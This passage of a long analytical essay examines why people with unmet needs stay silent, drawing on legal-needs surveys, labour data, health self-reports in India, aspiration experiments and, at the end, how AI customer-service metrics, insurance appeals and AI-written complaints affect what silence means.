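Castillo's figures show a similar difference between men and women at the other end of the labour market, though they don't cover rejections. A year later, 28% of the discouraged men and 27% of the discouraged women were working. But more of the men were unemployed, which usually means looking for work (21%, compared with 11% of the women), and more of the women no longer wanted a job (42%, compared with 32% of the men). Child care could explain much of this difference.

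### Silent clients of lawyers

People with a legal problem often don't think of it as legal. Researchers who study legal needs therefore tend to describe ordinary events, such as an employer withholding wages, and ask respondents whether any of them has happened to them and what, if anything, they did about it. Hazel Genn's *Paths to Justice* (1999), an influential survey in England and Wales, took this approach. This method picks up people who would have answered "no" if asked whether they had a legal problem, as long as they remember the event and regarded it as a problem of some kind.

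One such problem is bad service from a lawyer. The Legal Services Board oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. *Silent sufferers* (Berggren, 2022) reviewed research for the Board on why dissatisfied clients don't complain. In the Board's 2019 survey of legal needs, 7% of clients were fairly or very dissatisfied with their main provider, and 37% of those took no action. A later survey by the Legal Services Consumer Panel found that about 35% of dissatisfied clients didn't complain.

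Inaction seems to be less common among consumers in general. Berggren cites estimated inaction rates of 11% for harmful experiences in the UK in 2020–21 and 23% for consumers in the European Union. All these figures are far below the textbook claim, cited by Liang, that as many as 95% of dissatisfied customers never tell the company. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because people can take action without complaining to the company. Berggren also counts clients who quietly switch to another lawyer as silent sufferers, although in Hirschman's terms they have chosen exit.

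The reasons people give for not acting vary between surveys. In the UK government's consumer survey, the most common was that the problem wasn't serious enough. In a 2006 study by Voorhees and colleagues, time and effort came first, followed by the company's poor reputation or unresponsiveness. People in financial difficulty were less likely to know whom to contact. In the Board's survey, dissatisfied clients who did nothing were more likely to have low confidence in dealing with legal matters than those who acted (52% compared with 42%).

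The remedies that Berggren recommends, such as simpler procedures and more openness to complaints, would probably help clients who found complaining difficult or pointless. They would do less for clients who thought their problem too small. Some of those clients were surely right, since not every late reply from a solicitor deserves a formal complaint. Others may have been so used to bad service that a serious failing seemed minor. Both groups would give the same answer, "not serious enough".

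### When few people quit

The same approach can help to explain why people stay in their jobs. The US quits rate is the share of employees who leave voluntarily in a month, excluding retirements and transfers. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that it slipped to 2.1% in October 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) describes the rate as a measure of workers' "willingness or ability to leave jobs", so a fall could mean that fewer workers want to leave or that fewer are able to.

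Two further measures help to separate willingness from ability: the number of suitable vacancies, and the share of workers who would like to move.

| When few people quit | Many want to move | Few want to move |
|---|---|---|
| Many suitable vacancies | Something else is keeping them, such as the cost of moving | Most are probably content |
| Few suitable vacancies | Many have no alternative | They may be content or may have stopped hoping |

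Late 2025 fits the bottom left of the table fairly well. The Bureau first estimated that October's quits rate at 1.8%, a figure it later revised. Fioroni's *U.S. Worker Thriving Declines as Job Market Pessimism Grows* reports that, at about the same time, the polling company Gallup found 51% of US workers were looking for another job or watching for opportunities. Only 28% thought it was a good time to find a good job, down from about 70% in mid-2022. More than half of the people who had applied for a job in the past 30 days hadn't had an interview.

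The 51% overstates how much workers wanted to leave, because only 11% were actively looking for a new job and the other 40% were just watching for one. The total has never been below 42% in Gallup's surveys since 2015, so it is normal for many workers to be at least open to leaving. Among those looking or watching, 44%, or about 22% of all workers, cited dissatisfaction with something about their job. The others were hoping for something better or different.

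Gallup also asked why people stayed. About 30% of workers felt stuck, and 43% said they stayed mainly because leaving would be too difficult or costly. In this second group, 69% said they couldn't afford to lose their pay or benefits, and 51% said it would be hard to find a comparable job. Some of these people must be trapped, but someone with an unusually well-paid job might also say they can't afford to lose their salary. The share who felt stuck is probably a better measure of how many people want to leave and can't.

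By October 2026 vacancies had recovered somewhat, to 4.6% of all filled and unfilled jobs, the highest rate since May 2024. Irwin reports that vacancies rose by 214,000 in total that month, including 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. Those two increases exceed the total, so vacancies in the rest of the economy must have fallen by about 56,000. The small fall in quits would have been more encouraging if vacancies had recovered in every occupation. A restaurant manager whose waiters had stopped quitting would have learned little from the national figure. It would be more useful to look at local vacancies for waiters and ask the staff, anonymously, whether they would leave if they found a similar job elsewhere.

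### Memory, missing respondents and lowered expectations

All of these surveys depend on what people remember. A tenant who spent three weeks arguing with a landlord about a broken boiler will probably remember it a year later, but one who just put on a jumper may not. If people forget the problems they ignored faster than the ones they acted on, a survey will overestimate the asking rate. Asking about the past month instead of the past year would help, but fewer respondents would have had a problem, so the sample would need to be larger.

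People who have given up on institutions may also be the least likely to answer a survey. Suppose half of the people with a need asked for help and half stayed silent. If 60% of the first group respond but only 30% of the second, the share who asked will appear to be 67% instead of 50%. Researchers usually adjust their results to match the population on characteristics such as age and income. That corrects the error only if silent people who respond are similar to silent people of the same age and income who don't. A fearful tenant may also respond but say that nothing is wrong.

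People don't always give the reasons they acted on, and their answers depend partly on how the question is asked. Until 1994, Americans who wanted a job could give several reasons for not looking, and anyone who mentioned a reason such as child care did not count as discouraged, whatever else they said. Since then they have had to choose a main reason. A mother might stop looking because the only jobs she could get would pay less than a nursery costs. She could honestly answer either that she can't arrange child care or that there is no work for her, but only the second answer could get her counted as discouraged.

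The hardest problem is respondents who have come to expect so little that they say there was no need. Berggren reports some evidence that older consumers are less likely to say they have had an unsatisfactory experience, but those who do behave much like younger people. Older people may get better service, or they may be more willing to put up with bad service.

If older people are more willing to put up with poor service, the usual figures will hide this. For example, a hypothetical law firm serves 100 younger and 100 older clients equally badly. Of the younger clients, 80 say they are dissatisfied, but only 50 of the older ones do. In each group, 60% of the dissatisfied clients complain.

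| | Younger clients | Older clients |
|---|---|---|
| Received bad service | 100 | 100 |
| Said they were dissatisfied | 80 | 50 |
| Complained | 48 | 30 |
| Share of dissatisfied clients who complained | 60% | 60% |
| Share of badly served clients who complained | 48% | 30% |

A researcher who had only the survey would find that both groups were equally willing to complain and that the older clients had fewer problems. The true asking rate is

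share who recognise the problem × share of those who ask.

The survey measures only the second of these. Researchers would need an independent check of the lawyers' work, or a way to correct for lowered expectations, to find the 50 older clients who said that everything was fine.

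## Testing whether people have come to want less

To find people whose expectations have fallen, researchers have to look at what standards people judge by and whether those standards change when people's options change.

### Happy peasants and frustrated achievers

In *Frustrated Achievers*, Graham and Pettinato (2001) compared measured changes in people's living standards in Peru and Russia with the changes people reported. In Peru, they used 500 households whose spending researchers had tracked since at least 1991. In 2000, they asked each household to compare its economic situation with its situation 10 to 15 years earlier. Among households whose spending had risen by 30% or more, 44% said they were worse off and only 30% said they were better off. Among those whose spending had fallen by 30% or more, 23% said they were better off.

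The Russian figures, from more than 2,000 households between 1995 and 1998, were more negative. Of the households whose income had at least doubled, 72% said things had got worse, close to the 76% among those that had lost income.

Among the Peruvian households that had moved up, the poorest fifth by spending were less often dissatisfied than the middle fifth, with 36% giving a negative answer compared with 51%. The figure was 49% in towns and 20% in the countryside.

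Graham (2009), in *Why Societies Stay Stuck in Bad Equilibrium*, describes the "happy peasant and frustrated achiever" problem and offers three explanations. Poor people who say they are content may be naturally cheerful, or they may have lowered their expectations. Restless people may also be more likely to escape poverty and remain restless afterwards. Only lowered expectations would count as aspiration suppression.

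Whatever the explanation, this pattern is a problem for anyone who uses requests to decide where help should go. A family that has just moved to a better district may complain about weak water pressure because the neighbours have strong showers, while a family that shares one tap with the whole street says nothing. Graham, quoted by the World Bank, asks how Guatemala will ever improve its health care if Guatemalans are more satisfied with it than Chileans are with theirs.

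Graham extends the argument to crime. She argues that where crime is common in Latin America, people get used to it, so victims feel less stigma and are less likely to report it. But she also notes that the police are less likely to act on a petty theft when such thefts are common. Victims who know this may just be discouraged from reporting, so either explanation could account for a low reporting rate.

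The Peruvian survey asked people to look back to between 1985 and 1990, but for most households the spending figures start in 1991, after hyperinflation and a deep recession. A family could easily have been better off than in 1991 and still worse off than in 1985, in which case its answer was correct. People may also have misremembered, since those without a regular wage find it hard to recall what they earned. When Graham and Pettinato asked about housing, which is easier to remember, 44% said theirs had improved and only 14% said it had got worse.

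The evidence for happy peasants is weaker than the evidence for frustrated achievers. Most poor Peruvians didn't say that life had improved. The most common answer in the poorest fifth was that it was the same (41%), and rural people tended to avoid extreme answers. The poorest fifth also knew they were poor, placing themselves on average on the third step of a nine-step ladder from poorest to richest.

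People can also be cheerful and still see clearly what they lack. Graham found that Afghans were about as happy as Latin Americans, but they rated their lives well below the world average when asked to compare them with the best possible life. A high happiness score is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped wanting things. Asking about a specific problem, such as bad health, and checking the answer is a better test.

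### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument of this kind. The southern Indian state of Kerala has one of the country's lowest death rates, and the eastern state of Bihar has one of the highest. Yet in three successive national surveys, Keralites reported the most illness, about three times the Indian average, and Biharis the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralites, according to Unite For Sight, a health charity that summarises Sen's argument.

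Sen's explanation was that people judge their health by what they have learned to expect. Someone with little schooling, in a place with few doctors, may think a treatable illness is a normal part of life. If a health ministry sent doctors wherever people reported the most illness, it would send them to Kerala.

The pattern has lasted. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* (2024) gives Kerala's reported illness per 1,000 people as 112 in 1995, 370 in 2014 and 294 in 2018, compared with 56, 106 and 79 for India as a whole. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) finds that Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and several other northern states stayed far below the national average across surveys, even though the definitions of illness changed.

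Some of Kerala's extra illness is probably real. People who live longer have more time to develop heart disease and diabetes, and people with a doctor nearby are more likely to learn that they have them. So comparing the two states doesn't by itself show that Biharis overlook their illnesses.

In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested Sen's idea on individuals. If disadvantaged people fail to notice illness, the least educated should report less of it. In national surveys from 1995 to 2004, people with no education instead reported more illness than the most educated and rated their general health as worse. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that researchers have been too dismissive of what people in poor countries say about their health.

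Sen and Subramanian can both be right, because Sen compares states and Subramanian compares people with different amounts of schooling. The invented figures below show the share of people who report an illness in two states with 1,000 people each.

| | Less educated | More educated | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier state | 30% of 200 | 25% of 800 | 26% |
| Less healthy state | 12% of 700 | 8% of 300 | 11% |
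| Both states | 16% of 900 | 20% of 1,100 | 18% |

Subramanian and colleagues found that, within each state, less educated people report more illness. Sen observed that people in the healthier state still report more than twice as much illness as people in the other. Someone who ignored which state people lived in would conclude that educated people were sicker.

Subramanian's test also can't show that the least educated report all their illness. Suppose 40% of them are ill, compared with 20% of the most educated, but they notice only half of their illnesses while the most educated notice nine-tenths. The two groups will report rates of 20% and 18%. The difference is in the expected direction, so the data pass the test, but half of the illness among the least educated goes unreported. Underreporting of this kind may be common. *Does reporting heterogeneity bias the measurement of health disparities?*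 cites an observation by the economist Adam Wagstaff that income gaps in malnutrition and mortality tend to be wider than gaps in self-reported health.

Medical tests can reveal illness that people don't report. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared survey answers with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the answers greatly understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many of these people had probably never been diagnosed and didn't know they were ill. Their expectations about health may have been normal.

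Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, came closer to measuring expectations. They used a survey that recorded the disabilities, chronic illnesses and hospital stays of 33,940 people aged 60 or over and asked them to rate their health as excellent, good, fair or poor. They checked whether people with the same recorded problems gave the same rating. They found that standards for rating health differed between regions, especially among women, but found little sign that they differed by education.

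This gives Sen some support, though the regional pattern is mixed. Old people in the South, which includes Kerala, were less likely than those in the East, which includes Bihar, to call their health good or excellent (8% compared with 9%), but also less likely to call it poor (19% compared with 23%). Chen and Mahal's estimates for educated people in towns suggest that this is partly because southerners avoid extreme answers. The method also cannot distinguish uneducated people being healthier from their being more lenient by the same amount at every point on the scale, so the lack of a difference by education is weaker evidence against Sen than it seems.

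### Anchoring vignettes

A more direct way to compare people's standards is to have everyone judge the same case. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed this method, called anchoring vignettes. An interviewer describes a fictional person and asks respondents to rate how serious that person's problem is, then to rate their own on the same scale.

For example, the interviewer might say that Ravi walks 200 metres easily but gets breathless after a kilometre or on the stairs. Two women then rate his difficulty moving around, and their own, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

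| | Rating of Ravi | Rating of herself | Compared with Ravi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2 | 2 | About the same |
| Priya | 4 | 3 | Better |

Priya is probably healthier than Asha, because Priya thinks she moves more easily than Ravi does, while Asha thinks she is about as mobile as he is. Asha rates her own health higher because she has a lower standard.

Dasgupta (2018), in *Systematic measurement error in self-reported health*, explains that the method works only if everyone understands the description in the same way and judges themselves by the standard they apply to the fictional person. A proud man might break the second condition by calling Ravi's breathlessness serious but the same breathlessness in himself trivial.

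Dasgupta used a 2007–2009 survey of 10,873 adults in six Indian states. It had 40 questions that asked people to rate the severity of a case, on topics such as pain, sleep and eyesight, and each respondent answered ten. People in the two least developed states, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh, rated 31 of the 40 cases as significantly milder than people elsewhere did. They rated only one as worse. They also rated their own health better than performance tests, diagnoses and interviewers' observations suggested. This is good evidence that people in poorer places have lower standards for health.

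Education also had no consistent link with how serious people rated the cases, but better-educated people rated their own health as better, even after Dasgupta allowed for the test results. Perhaps the tests missed some real differences in health, or educated people judged themselves more leniently than they judged others. Dasgupta thinks the data support the assumption that people judge themselves and the cases by the same standard. This seems more convincing for the comparison between states than for education.

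In *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) used a different method to ask 2,311 Indian adults how they valued described states of health. Each respondent imagined living for ten years in a given state, such as with severe pain and some trouble walking, and then said how many years in perfect health would be just as good. An answer of six years gives that state a value of 0.6.

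The average value was 0.152 among the poorest fifth of respondents and 0.161 among the richest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jyani and colleagues conclude that people's social position doesn't distort how they report their health, contrary to Sen. That goes too far, because where people live is also part of their position, and the averages ranged from 0.061 in Tamil Nadu to 0.273 in Haryana. The interviewer also described every condition, so the study couldn't show whether people would notice these conditions in themselves. And 301 interviews were dropped because respondents said they hadn't understood the task, which may have removed some of the least educated.

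A landlord could use the same idea to study why tenants don't complain. Suppose an interviewer describes a flat where mould on the bedroom wall has gone untreated for three months. Tenants who call this unacceptable, but have similar mould at home and haven't reported it, are probably discouraged. If tenants who have lived in bad housing for years say the flat sounds fine, and newcomers with similar incomes don't, the long-standing tenants have probably lowered their standards.

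### "Cannot afford" and "do not want"

Vignettes measure how bad people think a problem is, while poverty researchers ask more simply what people want. In the *Breadline Britain* survey of 1983, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley gave respondents a list of items, such as a warm coat or a damp-free home. For each item that people lacked, the survey separated those who couldn't afford it from those who didn't want it. Researchers usually count only the first group as deprived, which respects people's tastes but takes every "do not want" at face value.

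In *Sour Grapes* (2006), the Swedish sociologist Björn Halleröd used Swedish survey data to test whether people who say they "do not want" something are simply expressing taste. If so, the answer should have little to do with how much money they have, whereas poor people should give it more often if they have adapted to what they can afford. Halleröd's results pointed to some adaptation, which means that the usual measure of deprivation can miss some of it among people who are used to being poor.

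The invented figures below show how large the effect could be. They cover 1,000 comfortable and 1,000 poor households, and the item is a week's holiday each year.

| | Comfortable | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Take a holiday | 900 | 350 |
| Cannot afford one | 10 | 450 |
| Do not want one | 90 | 200 |

The usual method counts 450 poor households as deprived of a holiday. Another 200 say they do not want one. If poor people liked holidays as much as comfortable people do, only about 90 households would say this, so about 110 of the 200 may have adapted. Adding them would raise the number of deprived households to about 560.

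Those 110 answers may have reasons other than adaptation. Some people would rather tell a stranger that they don't want a holiday than that they can't pay for one. Others may be too ill to travel or have nobody to go with. Poor households may also differ from comfortable ones in age.

The UK government's Family Resources Survey partly addresses this problem by giving pensioners more answers to choose from. They can say that something is too much trouble, that their health prevents it, or that it is "not a priority for me on my current income". The last answer is useful because it fits someone who has stopped thinking about holidays but might start again with more money. Following the same people as their incomes change would be even more informative. If most of those who said they didn't want a holiday book one within a year of getting a better pension, their earlier answer had more to do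 with their income than their tastes.

### Raising aspirations by experiment

Researchers can show people what others like them have achieved and see whether this changes what they want, though they can seldom give them a better pension for the same purpose. Tanguy Bernard, Stefan Dercon, Kate Orkin and Alemayehu Seyoum Taffesse ran such a test with films in a remote part of rural Ethiopia, described in *The Future in Mind* (2014). They invited randomly chosen villagers to watch short documentaries about people from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or business without help from the government or charities. A second random group watched an Ethiopian entertainment programme, to check whether going to see a film was enough to change people's answers. A third group was only surveyed.

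Bernard and colleagues asked people what income, possessions, social standing and schooling for their children they hoped to achieve, and gave more weight to whatever each person thought most important. Six months after the screenings, aspirations had risen among people who had seen the documentaries but not in the other two groups. The documentary group also saved more, used credit more, spent more on their children's schooling and had more of their children enrolled. A follow-up about five years later reported that some of the benefits had lasted, including those for children's education.

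These are impressive results for a few short films. The villagers had no more land or money than before, so some of them could have done more all along, and their low aspirations had not simply reflected what their circumstances allowed.

It is less clear whether the films made people want more or showed people who already wanted more that it was possible. On Baber's view, the villagers' preferences need not have changed. The films also had less effect on people whose aspirations were lower to begin with, and these people are the most likely to be missing from a count of requests. Bernard and colleagues didn't study whether the villagers went on to ask more of the government.

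Seeing a woman lead can have a similar effect. Indian law reserves the post of village leader for a woman in some randomly chosen villages. Lori Beaman and colleagues studied the results in West Bengal in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012). Parents there tended to have higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters. In villages where the post had been reserved for a woman twice, this gap was 25% smaller than in villages where it had never been reserved. The gap between boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32% smaller. Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job prospects had improved, so they think the leaders mattered mainly as role models. However, this experiment isolates the effect of role models less well than the Ethiopian one, because a leader also makes decisions that may affect girls' lives.

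Higher aspirations can do harm if people can't fulfil them. In *Aspirations and Financial Decisions* (2022), David McKenzie, Aakash Mohpal and Dean Yang encouraged poor entrepreneurs in the Philippines to set more ambitious savings goals. The entrepreneurs set higher goals, but nearly all fell far short of them. Two years later they had saved no more than the comparison group, were borrowing and investing less, and felt less in control of their lives. An office that encourages people to expect more and then fails to deliver could receive fewer requests than before.

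None of these experiments shows that anything had suppressed people's aspirations beforehand. Aspirations can rise without having been suppressed, as when an advertisement makes a contented person want something.

### Whether outsiders can judge what people want

The idea of suppressed aspirations is open to abuse. An official can record a need if a woman says that she needs better housing, and a suppressed aspiration if she says that she is happy where she is. No answer she gave would then count against the official's theory that she wants better housing.

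Khader warns that observers may misread a trade-off as a preference for something bad, or treat an unfamiliar way of life as a deprived one. For example, a widow who turns down a modern flat and stays in a damp house may hate the damp as much as anyone, but want to stay near the friends who live on her street.

Elster looks at how a preference came about. A monk who decides to live without possessions has shaped his own desires, whereas the fox's opinion of the grapes changed without his noticing. One sign is whether the person had a choice. If the widow could really have had the flat and still said no, she wasn't just making the best of what she had. Another sign is whether the preference lasts when the options change. Someone who learns from experience to prefer village life should still prefer it after a city job comes up. If the preference flips each time the job appears or disappears,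 it probably depends on what is available.

This protects monks and contented villagers from officials who think they know better than them what they should want. But the history of a preference is hard to establish, and a bad history doesn't make a preference wrong. A woman whose parents allowed her to train only as a nurse may turn out to love nursing.

Nussbaum relies less on history. She argues that everyone should be able to have certain things, such as adequate food, bodily safety and education, whether or not they currently ask for them. She answers the charge of paternalism by saying that governments should provide the opportunity and leave people free not to use it. For example, only someone with enough food can choose to fast. This approach works well for a clinic or a school for adults, but it is harder to apply when people can't easily refuse the offer, as when a city demolishes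 a slum to give its residents better homes. Somebody also has to decide which things everyone should be able to have.

Khader would start by talking to the people concerned. She treats a preference that conflicts with basic flourishing as a reason to investigate. She also holds that people rarely adapt their preferences in every part of their lives. A woman who thinks she deserves less food than her husband may still have firm, well-considered views about her daughter's schooling. Such a woman can help work out what should change, and whether she would endorse the change is part of the evidence.

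Khader's approach, combined with Nussbaum's limit on what may be done in response, seems the best of the three for interpreting silence. Suspected suppression can justify giving people information, a visit or an offer they are free to decline, but it rarely justifies overruling them. Taking contentment at face value isn't neutral either, because it benefits whoever would otherwise have to pay for the repairs.

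### Evidence that would point to suppression

Suppose few tenants in a block have asked for repairs, though an inspector has found that most of the flats are damp. The results below would help distinguish three explanations.

| What the landlord does | Tenants are satisfied | Tenants are discouraged | Tenants' aspirations are suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the flat is damp | They say yes, but don't mind | They say yes, and do mind | They say no, or that all flats are like this |
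| Describes a similar flat elsewhere | They call it damp but tolerable | They call it unacceptable | They call it normal |
| Offers a free and easy repair | Most decline | Most accept at once | Many decline at first |
| Lets them spend time in a dry flat, then repeats the offer | Most still decline | Few are left to accept | Many more accept, and later say they wouldn't go back |

The last row is the most important, because satisfied and suppressed tenants may both decline the first offer. It helps to make the same offer to people who have always had dry homes. If they wouldn't put up with the damp, it is unlikely that tenants in the block simply like it. Tenants who accept as soon as someone explains that damp can be cured probably lacked information. If they change their minds only after living without damp, that is better evidence of suppression.

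A refusal is good evidence of satisfaction only if the offer is credible. Tenants who suspect that the landlord will raise the rent after the repair may say they like their flat as it is. Making the offer through an organisation they trust, with a written promise not to raise the rent, would remove some of these doubts.

By these standards, Nussbaum's account of Andhra Pradesh is suggestive but incomplete. The government programme gave the women information and encouragement at the same time, and there was no comparison group. Such a group could have been women in similar villages who learned only that clean water was available. Baber's reading would look right if they had demanded it just as quickly, and Nussbaum's would look right if they had shown little interest.

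## Silence as a measure of success in automated services

A company whose software answers thousands of customers a day can't interview them all, as a landlord could with a few hundred silent tenants. It needs a rule that a computer can apply to every conversation, and some of these rules count silence as success.

Intercom, a software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers customers' questions by chat and email. Businesses pay $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, for example by typing "Ok thanks". It also counts "assumed resolutions", in which the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help.

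The rule has some safeguards. Fin must have given a real answer, so a reply to a greeting doesn't count, nor does a question from Fin that the customer ignores. If Fin detects that a customer is frustrated and hands the conversation to a person, the business pays nothing. If a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period.

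But according to Intercom's help page, a customer who finds the answer useless and leaves still counts as an assumed resolution. Intercom also marks a conversation as resolved, and charges for it, when a customer asks for a person but goes quiet without giving the details that the business has set Fin to collect first. The deduction for returning customers covers only those who come back to the same conversation, so someone who phones instead, complains to a regulator or takes their business elsewhere still counts as a success.

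The invented example below shows what could happen if a business made it harder to reach a person. Each column covers 1,000 customers who got an answer from Fin.

| | Person easy to reach | Person hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the answer helped | 200 | 200 |
| Leave satisfied without saying so | 250 | 250 |
| Leave dissatisfied without saying so | 150 | 350 |
| Ask for more help | 400 | 200 |
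| Resolution rate | 60% | 80% |
| Share of customers Fin helped | 45% | 45% |

The resolution rate rises by a third because 200 more people have given up. The business also pays Intercom an extra $198 for them.

In the summer of 2026, Intercom changed how it calculates the resolution rate. Fin's help page gives the example of a business where Fin took part in 750 conversations in a month and resolved 250 of them, a rate of 33% under the old calculation. In another 250, Fin had no opportunity to answer, for instance because the business had set it to pass certain topics to staff. The new calculation leaves those out, so the rate becomes 250 out of 500, or 50%.

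This is a recording change, since the same 250 customers got the same answers. The new rate is arguably a better measure of how well Fin answers questions, and Intercom announced the change. It also kept the automation rate, the share of all conversations that Fin resolves, which is 25% under both definitions. But the conversations that the new rate leaves out include those in which the customer asked for a person straight away, and some of these customers presumably didn't want to talk to an AI agent. A manager who compared an old report with a new one could easily mistake the change in definition for an improvement in service.

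### Customers who leave without telling anyone

Companies had trouble interpreting silence in chats with human staff too. A customer types a question while waiting in a queue, an agent eventually replies, and the customer writes nothing more. The reply may have solved the problem, or the customer may have left before it arrived. The message times look the same in both cases, and companies generally assume that they served the customer.

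*Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "silent abandonment" for customers leaving the queue without closing the chat. At 17 Western companies, between 3% and 70% of conversations fit a pattern that could be silent abandonment, with an average of 22%. These figures are upper limits, because some of these customers got the help they needed.

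To separate the two groups, Castellanos and colleagues used about 332,000 conversations from an American telecommunications company in May 2017. They read 650 of the ambiguous ones and judged that 308 customers had left and 342 had been there to receive the answer. They then trained a statistical model to make the same judgement from the words customers and agents used, how long the customer had waited and how long the agent had spent on the conversation. Customers who had left tended to write more urgently. On 100 conversations the researchers had set aside, the model agreed with the human readers 91% of the time.

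The company recorded 5.1% of customers as giving up waiting. The model classed just over half of the ambiguous conversations as silent abandonment, which added another 12.6% of all customers and brought the total to 17.7%. Including the silent ones also raised the company's estimate of the average time before customers gave up from 7.3 minutes to 15.9.

The estimate is probably a little high. In an earlier test, the model correctly identified 85% of the customers who had left but also wrongly flagged 24% of those who hadn't. If it made errors at the same rates across the whole dataset, the true share of silent abandonment would be about 11% of all customers, and total abandonment would still be three times what the company believed.

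Silent abandonment also wastes staff time. Company policy required agents to write at least twice more to a customer who didn't respond, with ten minutes between messages, and the system closed idle chats only after two hours. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that customers who had left took up 15.3% of the agents' capacity, costing $5,457 per agent per year. But most of that is time when the chat was open but nobody was writing. The same figures give about 6% if only the time up to the last message is counted. Agents handled about four chats at once, so an idle chat took up less of their capacity than the 15.3% suggests.

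One remedy would be to stop customers from writing until an agent is free. Those who leave silently would then be easy to spot, because they would never have written anything. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a transport company that did this, where 5.2% of customers left silently, about a quarter of everyone who gave up. But in the later version, customers who could write while they waited were willing to wait almost three times as long, so the remedy would probably drive more people away.

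These percentages don't carry over to Fin, because an AI agent replies within seconds. Customers have hardly any queue to leave, and those who go quiet have usually seen an answer. Silent abandonment isn't always a sign of unmet need, since some customers solve the problem themselves or phone instead.

Companies can also cause the silence by closing a chat too soon. In *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov analysed 70,662 chats between customers and human agents at an American food delivery company in late 2021. Only 5,145 (7%) ended with a clear sign of success, such as the customer saying thank you. In the other 93%, the outcome was unclear, except for 96 chats in which the customer came back within an hour and complained that the system had cut them off.

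From these examples, they estimated that the system had closed 19% of all chats too early. That would be about 70% of the chats it closed automatically, which seems high, and the estimate depends on only 96 confirmed cases. The finding that thanks are rare is more reliable. If Fin's customers are similar, a business that counted only confirmed resolutions would miss most of its successes. Counting assumed resolutions as well means including an unknown number of failures.

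### Insurance denials that nobody appeals

When a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment, an appeal is often the only sign that the patient disagrees. Many older Americans get their government health cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage plans, and doctors often need the insurer's approval before treating them. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals.

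It is tempting to conclude that insurers were wrong about 80% of the time and that some 2.9 million patients lost an appeal they never made. That would be true only if the denials people appealed were typical of the rest. If u is the share of the other denials that insurers would have reversed on appeal, the share for all denials is

0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × u.

This could be anything from 9%, if none of the other appeals would have succeeded, to 98%, if all of them would have.

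There are reasons to expect u to be fairly low. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a good argument, so appeals, like the claims people still brought despite tribunal fees, are not a random sample. KFF points out that some requests may have failed at first only because documents were missing, and those appeals are easy to win. But the sickest patients may have strong cases and no energy to pursue them, which would make u higher.

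Comparing insurers doesn't settle whether people appeal their strongest cases first. If they always did, insurers with low appeal rates should reverse a large share of the denials appealed. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6% of denials, but also the lowest reversal rate, at 51%. Kaiser is unusual, though, because it generally runs its own hospitals.

Appeals are much rarer among people who buy their own insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal government's online marketplace. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers there denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million claims. People appealed about 263,000 of these denials, or three in every thousand, and insurers upheld their decision in about two-thirds of the appeals.

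Some of this silence is harmless. These claims are for treatment patients have already had. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. If a doctor's office corrects the mistake in a new claim and the insurer pays, the original still counts as a denial, but the patient has nothing left to appeal. Another explanation is that patients don't know their options. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with marketplace insurance knew that they could take a denial to an outside reviewer.

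The same mistake about appeals turns up in arguments about algorithms. In 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the program had an error rate of about 90%, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the program is a guide and doesn't decide coverage. If both of the families' figures are right, they show that about two denials in every thousand were wrong, but not how many of the others were.

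KFF's figures don't separate denials made by algorithms from those made by people, so they can't show whether algorithms make more mistakes. In January 2026 the government began testing the use of AI to approve or refuse some treatments in traditional Medicare in six states. To learn how often the software is wrong, the government would need doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

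### Complaints and applications written with AI

Automated services make some silence harder to interpret, but language models make it easier to complain. A formal complaint used to take an evening to write and required some confidence with words. A chatbot can now write one in a minute, so people with the same problem are more likely to complain than they were in 2021.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. They estimated that AI had helped write about 15% of the text by August 2023 and 18% a year later. The apparent slowdown may only reflect AI-written text becoming harder to detect. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (20%, compared with 17%), so the tools may be helping people who used to find complaining difficult.

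Complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission have surged as people use AI to compile them, and its commissioners now ask for "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). A Welsh council has also noticed people using AI to write complaints about social services (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*).

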